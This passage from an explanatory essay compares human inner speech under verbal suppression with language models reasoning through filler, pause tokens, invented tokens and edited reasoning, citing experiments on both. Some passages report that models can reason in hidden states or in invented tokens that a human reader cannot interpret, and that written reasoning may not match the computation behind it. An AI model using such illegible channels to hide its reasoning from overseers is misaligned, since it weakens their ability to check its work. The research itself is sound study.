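Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, give a more detailed account of how this could happen. They put a row of slashes or other symbols before the question, then let the model reason in writing as usual. The model can't use these symbols to work on the question, because they come before it. Yet all six models scored higher on MATH-500, the set of competition problems, by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

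Their explanation starts with the first layer. Through attention, each word takes a weighted average of information from the text before it, and the weights have to add up to 1. Fifty slashes each receive a little weight, which leaves less for the real words. Because the slashes are identical, they all contribute nearly the same information. The result for each word is approximately

new output = λ × old output + a nearly constant shift,

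where λ is a number below 1. For instance, if the slashes take 10% of the weight, λ is 0.9. According to Shi and colleagues, this changes the next stage of the layer so that fewer of its values are close to zero and more are large. They found that digits, operators and conjunctions have an unusually high share of near-zero values, and they suggest that strengthening these values helps the model reason.

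To test the explanation, the researchers left out the slashes and directly moved some of the near-zero values further from zero. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.0% normally, 44.9% with slashes and 45.8% with the direct change. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.4%, 75.0% and 73.4%. If a model can get a similar gain without extra tokens, extra room to compute can't be the only possible reason filler helps.

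These gains are small, however. The direct change gave Qwen only 1 extra point, or 5 of the 500 problems, and worked well only with certain settings. A similar gain also doesn't prove that the slashes work in the same way. Their placement mattered a lot, too. Qwen's accuracy fell to 69.6% with the slashes at the very start of the prompt and to 51.2% with them at a random point. With the slashes at the end, the model kept writing slashes and got nothing right.

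Shi and colleagues also found that random sentences made performance worse, while 55 repetitions of the word "he" improved it. They attribute the improvement to repetition, because identical tokens all shift the result in the same direction, whereas a sentence adds information of its own. That might help explain why dots are often a safe choice, but not why a list of different animals helped Qwen3-235B.

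The shift probably doesn't explain the larger gains in other experiments. Filler before the question should also shift the model's values, but it did little or nothing for Claude Opus 4.5 and the models that Brauer and colleagues tested. Swapping the information stored at DeepSeek V3's dots could also make the model give the answer to a different question, which a constant shift can't do. Filler evidently helps some models by giving them room to work on the question, but it can help others without providing that room.

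### A model's equivalent of foot tapping

A model's equivalent of foot tapping would have to reproduce the filler's incidental effects but leave no room for work on the question.

Filler placed before the question is the easiest control to use, and it works even with models whose hidden states are not public. Opus 4.5 scored 7.3 points higher on multiplication and 8.3 points higher on nested arithmetic with "pause" filler after the question than with filler before it. These differences are the model's closest counterpart to a selective effect, but the match is imperfect because filler after the question also separates the question from the answer, and Shi and colleagues' results show that moving filler can change its side effects.

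Masked filler is a closer match, because it contains the same tokens in the same place. It splits the filler gain into two parts:

filler − immediate answer = (filler − masked filler) + (masked filler − immediate answer)

For Qwen3-235B with counting filler and no examples, the gain of 3.6 points splits into 0.2 points from processing the question at the filler positions and 3.4 points from everything else the filler does. If the transplants are a good guide, the same test on DeepSeek V3 should show a much larger gain from processing the question at those positions.

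Masking has drawbacks too. Researchers can do it only with models they can run themselves, and a model trained without such a mask may respond to it unexpectedly. The subtraction also works only if the two parts add up. If the model switches to a different procedure when the mask blocks its usual one, it can do well with masked filler even though it normally uses the filler positions for its calculation.

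Some filler makes a model perform worse. This is the most important problem for comparing filler with written reasoning, and neither control solves it. Counting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on nested arithmetic from 53% without filler to 32%. If the model would have scored 95% with written reasoning, replacing that reasoning with counting would lower its score by 63 points, but at least 21 of those points would be due to the counting itself.

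Researchers can reduce this risk by including worked examples, trying several kinds of filler and checking that the model still answers in the right format. If they report only the best filler, they should choose it on one set of problems and measure its effect on another, because luck will inflate the best of 17 scores.

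## Can people and models learn to do without the words?

Premise 4 is that a person or model without words doesn't switch to another method. If they do, both small and large losses become harder to interpret. When the other method works well, performance barely falls, so words can look useless even if the person normally relies on them. A large loss may only mean that the person has never practised the other method.

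Whether someone now uses words for a task is therefore a separate question from whether they need words to do it well. Suppose a woman adds three two-digit numbers with 93% accuracy while tapping her foot and 70% while repeating "the". She then practises for a month while repeating "the", learns to picture the digits in columns, and reaches 92%. The 23-point gap between tapping and repeating on the first day shows that she was using inner speech, but her 92% a month later shows that she didn't need it to add accurately.

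The suppression experiments described so far gave people little time to learn a new method, so they mostly tested whether people use words for these tasks. To find out whether people need words, we have to study those who have had longer to learn another method, such as trained abacus users who keep an exact count by picturing the beads.

### Skilled reasoners have more to lose

In a syllogism problem, people work out what follows from two statements, such as "All the bakers play chess" and "No chess players sing". In 1999, Gilhooly and colleagues found that suppression impaired performance on these problems only in people who were skilled at them. In 2001, Meiser and colleagues found a similar difference between trained and untrained people on problems built from words like "if" and "or".

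This is probably because unskilled people weren't working through the problems in the first place. They may guess, or pick a conclusion with "some" in it because one of the statements did. Repeating a syllable can't disrupt a procedure they aren't following, so the null result for unskilled people isn't evidence that anyone can solve syllogisms properly without words.

The loss among skilled people shows that they were using words, but not that skill at logic requires them. They may just have learned a verbal method. People who had learned to solve syllogisms by picturing overlapping circles might lose more from a spatial task than from a verbal one.

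Differences in skill can also hide an effect. If half of a group loses 16 points under suppression and the other half loses nothing, the average loss is 8 points, which a small experiment could easily miss.

People may also choose their strategy based on the interference they expect. Pilling and colleagues reported in 2003 that the advantage in telling apart colours with different names survived verbal interference when people couldn't predict which type of interference was coming. Perhaps people stop naming the colours only when they expect a verbal task. If so, some of the loss under predictable interference comes from this choice, and the interference itself may not have blocked the names completely.

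Some people even answer faster under suppression. This may be because they stop talking themselves through the task, which is slow, or because the regular beat speeds them up.

### People who report little inner speech

Anyone who rarely talks to themselves has had a lifetime to find other methods. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) compared 46 people who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. They were recruited from 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about habits such as thinking through problems by holding a conversation with themselves. Many people in the low group still reported some inner speech.

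Nobody had to repeat a syllable. Both groups did four tasks:

- Remember five printed words and type them in order.
- Look at two pictures, such as a bone and a cone, and decide whether their names rhyme.
- Add 3 to or subtract 3 from a series of numbers, as in the task-switching experiments.
- Decide whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs are identical.

The table shows the main results for the first three tasks. The last row gives the switch cost per answer when there were no signs.

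| Measure | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different-sounding words in the right position, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Similar-sounding words in the right position, out of 5 | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Correct on rhymes with matching spelling (sock, clock) | 92% | 84% |
| Correct on rhymes with different spelling (drawer, door) | 84% | 78% |
| Switch cost without signs | 272 ms | 268 ms |

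People with less inner speech remembered fewer words and made more mistakes on rhymes, but alternating between tasks slowed both groups by almost the same amount. In the silhouette test, people took about 80 milliseconds longer to tell apart two animals of the same kind than a cat and a dog. Nedergaard and Lupyan had expected this delay to be longer in people with more inner speech, because the shared name would make two cats seem more alike, but found no such difference.

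The switching result is surprising because all 16 papers in the review of verbal interference found that blocking words disrupted task switching. Both findings can be right if most people use words to keep track of the next operation but don't need to. A finger can mark which operation comes next about as well as the word "plus" can. In a news article from the University of Copenhagen (2024), Nedergaard says that some participants tapped with their index finger for one kind of problem and their middle finger for the other.

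No such substitute exists for rhymes. Whether "drawer" rhymes with "door" depends on how the words sound, so anyone who answers correctly without guessing must have access to the sounds. One way to get it is to say the words aloud. About half of each group said they had named the pictures aloud, and among these people, those with less inner speech were no less accurate than the others. Talking aloud also seemed to eliminate the difference between the groups in the memory task, where 13 people in the low group and 10 in the high group reported doing it. Participants chose whether to talk, so those who did may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that people with little inner speech can use words well when they say them aloud.

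### Did they really do without words?

The case for "used but not needed" depends on the low group having used fewer words while switching between adding and subtracting. The questionnaire measured reported experience, and people might use inner speech without noticing it. Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge that they can't tell whether the groups differ in the underlying process or only in their awareness of it.

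The memory results give some reason to worry about this. Both groups remembered fewer similar-sounding words than different-sounding ones, by 0.76 words in the high group and 0.67 in the low group. Part of this phonological similarity effect in the low group may come from people who said the words aloud, but many people who reported little inner speech still seem to have turned print into sound.

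The correlations between tasks are also hard to reconcile with a completely separate method. In the low group, people who remembered more words tended to be more accurate at alternating without signs (correlations of 0.30 to 0.50), which we wouldn't expect if they were all keeping track with their fingers. The correlations were weaker in the high group (0.16 to 0.30), but with fewer than 50 people per group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

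The study could also have missed a modest difference in switching. Nedergaard and Lupyan calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations between the groups, and a lower chance of detecting effects that depended on the type of list.

Other researchers have mostly debated a different claim, that some people have no inner speech at all, a condition Nedergaard and Lupyan call anendophasia. *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* (Lind, 2025) accepts the memory and rhyme results as an original contribution but finds no compelling evidence that anyone completely lacks inner speech. Both papers cite studies that interrupt people at random moments and ask what they were experiencing. A commentary on the two papers, *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, argues that this method aims to describe experience faithfully, which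 is different from validating a psychological construct.

Whether people need words for this task doesn't depend on how this argument is settled, because a person who talks to themselves all day but tracks the operations with a finger is as good an example as a person with no inner speech. A more direct test would have both groups do the lists under suppression. If people in the low group keep track with their fingers, repeating "the" should barely slow them down, while a finger-tapping task should slow them a lot. Tapping would then not be a neutral control, because it would block the method these people use.

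### Models that learned to pause

Researchers can control what a model has practised. In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) created a "pause" token and varied the stage of training at which they first introduced it. They studied two small models, one with about a billion parameters and one with 130 million.

During pretraining, when a model learns from general text, the researchers inserted pauses at random places in the text for some versions of each model. The pauses took up 10% of the positions, and the models didn't have to predict them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on nine tasks, in some cases with 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer.

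The table shows the larger model's scores out of 100 on five of the tasks. When pauses were used, it shows the better of the scores with 10 and 50 pauses.

| Task | No pauses | Pauses only from fine-tuning on | Pauses from pretraining on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 55.9 |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 34.8 |
| Recalling facts (Natural Questions) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
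| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

Pauses helped much more when the model was trained with them from pretraining onward. On SQuAD, they raised its score by 19.5 points, compared with 3.8 when they were introduced only in fine-tuning. The gain in maths was only 1 point, about as large as the variation between fine-tuning runs. The smaller model improved on six of the nine tasks but not on SQuAD, where the larger model had gained most.

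To check whether pretraining with pauses alone had improved the model, the researchers fine-tuned and tested a pause-pretrained model without pauses. It scored 38.4 on SQuAD, so most of the improvement to 55.9 came from having pauses before the answer.

The model also came to depend on the pauses. When Goyal and colleagues removed all of them from a model trained with pauses throughout, its performance dropped drastically. With half the usual number, it still did better than a model that had never used pauses.

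The drop shows that the trained model was using its pauses. It doesn't show that the tasks require them, because the ordinary model, which had never seen a pause, got the scores in the first column on the same tasks. Part of the drop presumably came from the trained model having no practice at answering immediately. An adult who has talked themselves through sums since childhood similarly lacks practice at doing them without words when an experimenter suddenly occupies their speech.

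In 2023, when no ordinary model was known to benefit from filler, Goyal and colleagues reasonably suggested that ordinary pretraining teaches models to answer quickly, which would explain why pauses or dots added later did so little. Claude Opus 4.5 and other recent models do benefit, apparently without any pause training, so pause training can't be a general requirement.

### Practising later

Models that don't learn to use filler during pretraining might learn with practice afterwards. Pfau and colleagues' models learned to use dots only through special training, and Cai and colleagues' modified model also had to practise on reasoning partly replaced by filler. Baherwani and colleagues tried to teach the skill to Qwen3-235B, which benefits from filler only in some settings.

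They first had Qwen imitate a model that was better at using filler, by fine-tuning it on filler sequences that Opus 4.5 wrote for arithmetic problems. Qwen got better at the problems, but it did just as well without the filler. This makes sense because the useful part of what Opus does happens in its hidden states, so copying a sequence like "1 2 3" doesn't teach a model to do arithmetic while writing it.

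They then tried reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Qwen could choose its own filler before multiplying two four-digit numbers, and the reward depended only on whether the product was correct. After about 30 training steps, it mostly wrote colours, fruits and the radio alphabet ("alpha, bravo, charlie").

In one run of 114 steps, the model's accuracy at multiplying without filler or worked examples rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. But in a test on 10,000 problems after reinforcement learning, it scored 73.2% without filler, 73.6% with random numbers supplied by the researchers, and 73.3% with random numbers it wrote itself. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

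The reward may explain why, since the model could earn it either by using the filler or by getting better at answering directly, and answering directly may have been easier to improve. The model's preferences for certain kinds of filler also show that a model can acquire a habit without gaining anything lasting from it, as a person might mutter through a task. These results come from one model, so they don't rule out success with other models or other rewards.

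### Reasoning in invented tokens

A model can also learn to do without English while still writing something useful. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens to several models' vocabularies. The tokens meant nothing at first, and the models had to learn to reason in them.

1. The researchers took problems with written reasoning and answers, and put a series of random new tokens between the reasoning and the answer.
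2. They trained the model while preventing the answer from attending to the written reasoning. The new tokens could still attend to it, so any help from the reasoning had to pass through the hidden states at those tokens.
3. They removed the written reasoning. The model now had to produce new tokens from the question alone, and they trained it on these tokens together with the correct answer.
4. They repeated this cycle three times, using tokens the model had chosen instead of random ones after the first round.
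5. They used reinforcement learning to favour tokens and answers that another language model rated highly.

The model could write at most 128 invented tokens before its answer. For comparison, the researchers tested a method that gradually removes written steps during training, which is the closest of these methods to having a person practise under suppression. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Token counts include the answer.

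| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens on MATH-500 | HotpotQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.4% | 1,205 | 51.1 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 | 49.0 |
| Written steps removed gradually | 88.6% | 169 | 52.7 |
| Invented tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 | 49.0 |
| Invented tokens, full training | 90.8% | 144 | 58.8 |
| Written reasoning, with reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 | 58.1 |

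With full training, the model scored 1.8 points lower on MATH-500 using the invented tokens than using written reasoning, a difference of nine problems, and slightly higher on HotpotQA. It wrote less than a tenth as much on the maths problems. Adding pauses only after pretraining made the model worse than the original, whereas Goyal and colleagues had found mixed results, with small gains on about five of their nine tasks.

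Gradual removal worked well for Qwen3-8B but not for every model. Granite 4.0 Micro, an IBM model with about 3 billion parameters, scored 71.4% on MATH-500 before any training and 69.8% after gradual removal.

The invented tokens differ from filler because the model chooses them for each question. There are 64 possible tokens, so each can carry up to 6 bits of information, and a sequence of 128 can carry up to 768 bits. The model also reads each token back in, as it does with written reasoning. The experiment therefore removes only the ordinary language, and the model can still pass information from one step to the next and use the extra serial depth.

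The order of the tokens also matters, unlike the order of identical dots. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, though some of this loss could come from the shuffled sequence being unfamiliar to the model.

These results are good evidence that the model doesn't need to write its reasoning in English on problems like those in MATH-500. The evidence is weaker for harder problems. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the model scored 24.4% with invented tokens and 25.6% with written reasoning, but its responses in the invented-token condition averaged 3,438 tokens. At most 128 of those can have been invented, so the model must have written an average of more than 3,300 ordinary tokens. It was probably still working through the problems in words as part of its answers.

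The model also needed written reasoning to learn the new tokens. With reinforcement learning alone, it did no better than the original model on MATH-500 and slightly worse on HotpotQA. Ramji and colleagues suggest that much more reinforcement learning might make the written examples unnecessary, but they didn't test this. Children may similarly need words to learn to think about beliefs.

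## Changing what the words say instead of removing them

Researchers can also leave a person's speech or a model's written reasoning in place and change only its meaning. Someone who says "Tuesday" before each sum speaks about as much as someone who says "plus". A model with "48 + 37 = 95" in its reasoning has as many positions to work with as one with "48 + 37 = 85". If the two versions lead to different results, a lack of time, effort or positions probably doesn't explain the difference.

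This also avoids the problem of serial depth, because a model given the wrong sum has "95" as input at its first layer and can continue from there.

For the sum 48 + 37 + 26, a researcher could replace the first written step in several ways.

| Replacement | What has changed | What it would mean if the model did just as well |
|---|---|---|
| "Forty-eight and thirty-seven make eighty-five" | The wording | It doesn't need the exact wording |
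| "48 + 37 = 95" | The result is wrong | It doesn't rely on the written result |
| "12 + 9 = 21" | The step belongs to another problem | It doesn't need text about this problem |
| "48 + 37 + 26" | The question appears again, with nothing worked out | It doesn't need the written step |

A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the wrong words can themselves make performance worse. A person who has to say "minus" when they should add may do worse than if they had said nothing. This would show that people process what they say, but not that they need to say "plus". To tell whether the right words help or the wrong words interfere, researchers also need a neutral condition, such as silence.

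### Naming the next task

If people silently say "plus" and "minus" to keep track of alternating tasks, saying the right word aloud should work just as well, while saying an unrelated word should interfere.

In 2000, Thomas Goschke varied what people said as they switched between identifying letters and identifying colours. Before each item, they named the upcoming task, said an unrelated word, or said nothing. People usually switch faster when they have more time to prepare. Naming the task preserved this benefit, but saying unrelated words largely removed it.

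Both groups spoke, so the movements of speech can't explain the difference between them. The result also rules out the idea that any words work equally well. But naming the task was not clearly better than staying silent, presumably because adults who are free to talk to themselves already do something similar.

Children may do this less often unprompted. Kray and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which naming the next task reduced mixing costs compared with both silence and irrelevant speech. Children aged 7 to 9 benefited more than older children and young adults.

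Their 2013 experiment compared naming only with silence, but it also tested whether practice matters. Eighty-nine children aged 8 to 13 saw pictures of dogs and cars in shades of blue and orange. In the picture task they decided whether each was a dog or a car, and in the colour task whether it was blue or orange. On the mixed lists they did each task twice in a row before switching. For half the session they said "picture" or "colour" before each item, and for the other half they said nothing.

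Children who started in silence had much lower mixing costs when they later named the tasks. Those who started by naming the tasks had about the same costs in both halves. Kray and colleagues concluded that naming helps only children who have already practised switching.

The published averages also fit a simpler explanation. The next table gives the mixing costs in milliseconds, averaged over the two age groups and two screen layouts.

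| Condition | In the first half of the session | In the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 264 | 204 |
| Naming the next task | 210 | 166 |

Each group of children appears on a diagonal. Those who began in silence went from 264 milliseconds to 166 when they switched to naming, and those who began by naming went from 210 to 204 when they switched to silence. But each column compares children with the same amount of practice, and the cost was lower with naming in both halves, by 54 milliseconds in the first and 38 in the second.

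So naming and practice may each have reduced the cost by about 50 milliseconds. The two effects would add up for children who named the tasks second and cancel out for those who named them first. These differences are imprecise because the columns compare different children. They weaken the claim that naming helps only after practice, but they don't prove that it helps beginners.

Naming the tasks also made the children less accurate. Their average error rate rose from 7.6% in silence to 10.4% with naming on the mixed lists, but only from 4.5% to 5.2% on the pure lists. Some of the gain in speed may have come from answering less carefully. Because the experiment didn't include irrelevant speech as a comparison, it can't show whether the children benefited from the meaning of "picture" or just from saying something at the right moment.

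One result suggests that the meaning did matter. For half of the children, the picture's position on the screen also showed which task was due. Among the older children who began in silence, naming reduced mixing costs by 150 milliseconds without this cue and by 60 with it, which makes sense if the word and the position provide the same information. But for the younger children the reductions were almost identical (92 and 91 milliseconds), and each of these groups had only about ten to twelve children.

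### Colour names that help and mislead

A colour name helps when it distinguishes the shades a person has to choose between, and can mislead when it doesn't. Suppose you see a greenish blue, think "blue", and a few seconds later have to pick it out from two patches. Remembering "blue" leads you to the right patch if the other one is green. But if the other one is a purer blue, the name fits both patches and fits the wrong one better.

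*The categorical perception of colors and facial expressions* (Roberson and Davidoff, 2000) used a memory task of this kind. People were more accurate when the two patches had different names. This advantage disappeared under verbal interference but not under visual interference.

If words only helped people pay attention or keep rehearsing, they should have helped with all the pairs. In *Categorical perception effects reflect differences in typicality on within-category trials*, Hanley and Roberson reanalysed the data to see which pairs people got wrong. They divided the trials with two shades of the same colour by whether the remembered shade was the better example of its colour or the one closer to the boundary.

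The 72 English speakers did as well when they had to remember a good example of a colour as when the two patches had different names. They did worse only when they had to remember the shade near the boundary and reject the better example. The trials with good examples and those with boundary shades used the same pairs of patches, so the patches can't have been harder to tell apart in one than in the other. Hanley and Roberson found the same pattern among speakers of Berinmo, in Papua New Guinea, and among the Himba of Namibia, at colour boundaries that English doesn't have.

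Verbal interference removed these differences. Accuracy fell when the patches had different names, but tended to rise for shades near a boundary. The same pattern appeared with facial expressions, such as faces blended from two emotions.

General distraction would be expected to lower accuracy on both kinds of trial. A rise makes more sense if interference stopped people from relying on a name that had been misleading them, much as repeating a syllable helped people remember the shape of a wrapped sweet. But the rise was not quite statistically significant in either data set, and Hanley and Roberson were looking for the pattern in experiments designed for another purpose. They also acknowledge that Pilling and colleagues had found no such difference between pairs of shades with the same name. They explain this by noting that Pilling's colours varied in lightness as well as hue, which made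 it less clear which shade was the better example.

In *Is color "categorical perception" really perceptual?* (2003), Pilling's team replicated Roberson and Davidoff's main result, but also showed that people could remember a colour's name despite verbal interference. So an experimenter who tries to remove the name can't be sure it has gone.

Showing people a wrong name avoids this problem, because the name doesn't have to disappear for the experiment to work. The method comes from the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the printed word names a different colour.

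Suegami and Michimata (2010), in *Effects of Stroop Interference on Categorical Perception in Simultaneous Color Discrimination*, used Stroop interference in a task with no memory demands. The advantage in telling apart colours with different names disappeared when people also saw a word for the wrong colour, but remained when they saw a word for the right colour or a row of crosses.

The true word did no such harm, so the harm can't have come from simply reading a word. The result with the crosses suggests that people don't need to see the right name, probably because they supply it themselves.

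In similar experiments, people had to remember blue or green patches for one or five seconds. A false name printed on the patch removed the advantage, and a true one made it larger. Words that appeared only later, on the two patches people had to choose between, had no clear effect on the advantage. So the name seems to matter when people first take in the colour, and they don't seem to name the two test patches and compare the names.

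Those experiments used only two colours, though, so the false name for a blue patch was always "green", which was also the name of the wrong choice whenever the two patches had different names. People might have picked the green patch because they had just read "green", even if they normally remember colours without words. A word like "yellow" would be a fairer test, because it is false but doesn't favour either patch.

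### Mistakes and paraphrases in a model's reasoning

Lanham and colleagues, who found in 2023 that dots did not improve their model's accuracy, also edited the model's written reasoning. In one test, they put a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its final answer changed. In the sum above, if the step is changed to "48 + 37 = 95" and the model answers 121 instead of 111, it has evidently used the written result.

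The effect varied greatly between sets of questions. Mistakes often changed the answers to algebra problems but rarely changed those to easy science questions. This fits the accuracy scores, which reasoning had raised far more on the algebra problems. So the model often used the steps it wrote, at least on the algebra problems.

In another test, researchers had the early part of the reasoning paraphrased before the model continued. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the model probably did not depend on particular wording, for example by using it to store information that a human reader would miss.

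When an inserted mistake doesn't change the model's answer, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have read the text carefully and noticed the error. A person who normally relies on their notes might also correct "48 + 37 = 95" if they found it there. This ambiguity is probably a bigger problem with current models, because they can solve many more problems without written steps and so can check the text against their own answer.

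A researcher could look for signs of correction in the text that follows, such as the model writing "85" after all. Stopping the model from writing more before its answer would leave less room for corrections, but it could still make them in its hidden states.

### Training on the steps of another problem

The models in these tests had learned from text in which the steps usually match the problem. In 2025, Stechly and colleagues changed the training instead, teaching models from scratch to find paths through mazes using examples that included a record of a standard search procedure called A*. The record lists the squares the procedure considers, in order, so a program can check whether each step is valid.

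Models trained with these records solved more mazes than models trained only on the solutions. But they sometimes wrote an invalid record and still gave a correct path, so a correct answer did not mean that the model had followed the procedure.

The researchers then paired each training maze with the record of a different maze. The format was still right, but the steps had nothing to do with that training maze. Models trained this way performed about as well as those trained on correct records, and in some cases did better on kinds of maze they had not seen in training.

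This shows that, at least for these mazes, the words do not have to be true to be useful. It also means that a rise in accuracy after training on written steps is not evidence that the model has learned to reason through them.

The text could still have carried useful information for the models. At test time they wrote their own records, and nothing in the training prevented them from using the tokens in their own way. A model could write "considered square 4, 7" whenever the maze had some feature, then read the tokens back in and use that information, even though the statement would be false as a description of a search.

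Ramji and colleagues' model, which learned to reason in invented tokens, shows that this is possible. But it was rewarded for useful tokens, while the maze models were trained to imitate records unrelated to the maze. The maze models may have used their records much less, or only for the extra computation that writing them allowed.

Researchers could test whether a maze model uses its own record by inserting the record from one maze before the model's answer to another. If accuracy stayed the same, the model would not need any information about the maze from its record. If accuracy fell, the original record must have carried information the model used, whatever its words appeared to mean.

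By contrast, the accuracy of He and colleagues' die-tracking models, which had learned from correct steps, fell to chance when random tokens replaced those steps. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results suggest that how much a model relies on the meaning of its text depends partly on how that text was used in training. Similarly, wrong labels would confuse someone who has always labelled the tasks correctly, but someone who has learned to treat the labels as noise might not notice.

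### Repeating the question

Repeating the question gives a model relevant text with no new information or worked-out steps. Comparing the repeated question with filler shows whether relevance alone helps.

Greenblatt made this comparison with the 907 competition problems on which counting had helped Claude Opus 4.5. The model had to answer immediately after the extra text, except in the last row of the table, where it could reason in writing.

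| Text before the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Rows of dots | 50% |
| Lorem ipsum (meaningless, Latin-looking text) | 51% |
| Counting to 300 | 51% |
| The question, repeated | 51% |
| Written reasoning | 91% |

Repeating the question helped Opus 4.5 no more than counting or lorem ipsum did. Making the filler relevant was therefore not enough to bring the model's score close to its score with written reasoning.

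As in Baherwani and colleagues' tests, changing what the prompt said about the filler made almost no difference to Opus 4.5.

The content of the extra text matters more for weaker models. Greenblatt found that repeating the question tended to help weaker models, such as Qwen3-235B, more than counting did, and more reliably. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, was the earliest model to show a measurable gain from either.

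To compare models of different ability, Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a good student. For models capable enough to benefit from repeats, the length of problem they could solve 50% of the time increased by a factor of about 1.3. This factor was roughly the same across those models, though it depends on Opus 4.5's guesses about how long people take.

Repeating the question might work better than counting because each position in a model can use only the text before it. The model therefore processes the beginning of a question before it has read the end, and a repeat lets it process the beginning again after reading the whole question. For example, suppose you draw two marbles from a bag of red and blue marbles. The chance that both are red is 1/5, the chance that both are blue is also 1/5, and the problem then asks how many marbles are in the bag. On the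 first pass, the model processes both probabilities before it reaches the question about the number of marbles.

The two chances are equal, so there must be as many red marbles as blue ones. If there are *n* of each, the chance of drawing two reds is

*n*/(2*n*) × (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1) = 1/5,

which gives *n* = 3, or six marbles in all. On a first reading, the model can't know that the numbers are equal until it reaches the second 1/5. On a second reading, it has this information from the start and can use it at every word of the question. Filler also comes after the whole question, so a capable model can do the same work there, but a weaker one may find it easier when the relevant words are in front of it again.

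A simpler explanation is that a repeated question is ordinary text, so it disrupts a weak model less than a long row of numbers does. Gemini 3 Pro, a strong model, did much worse on arithmetic with counting but better with repeats, so disruption clearly explains part of the difference for some models. Repeating a different question of the same length would help separate the two explanations, because it would be equally ordinary text but would not show the model the problem again.
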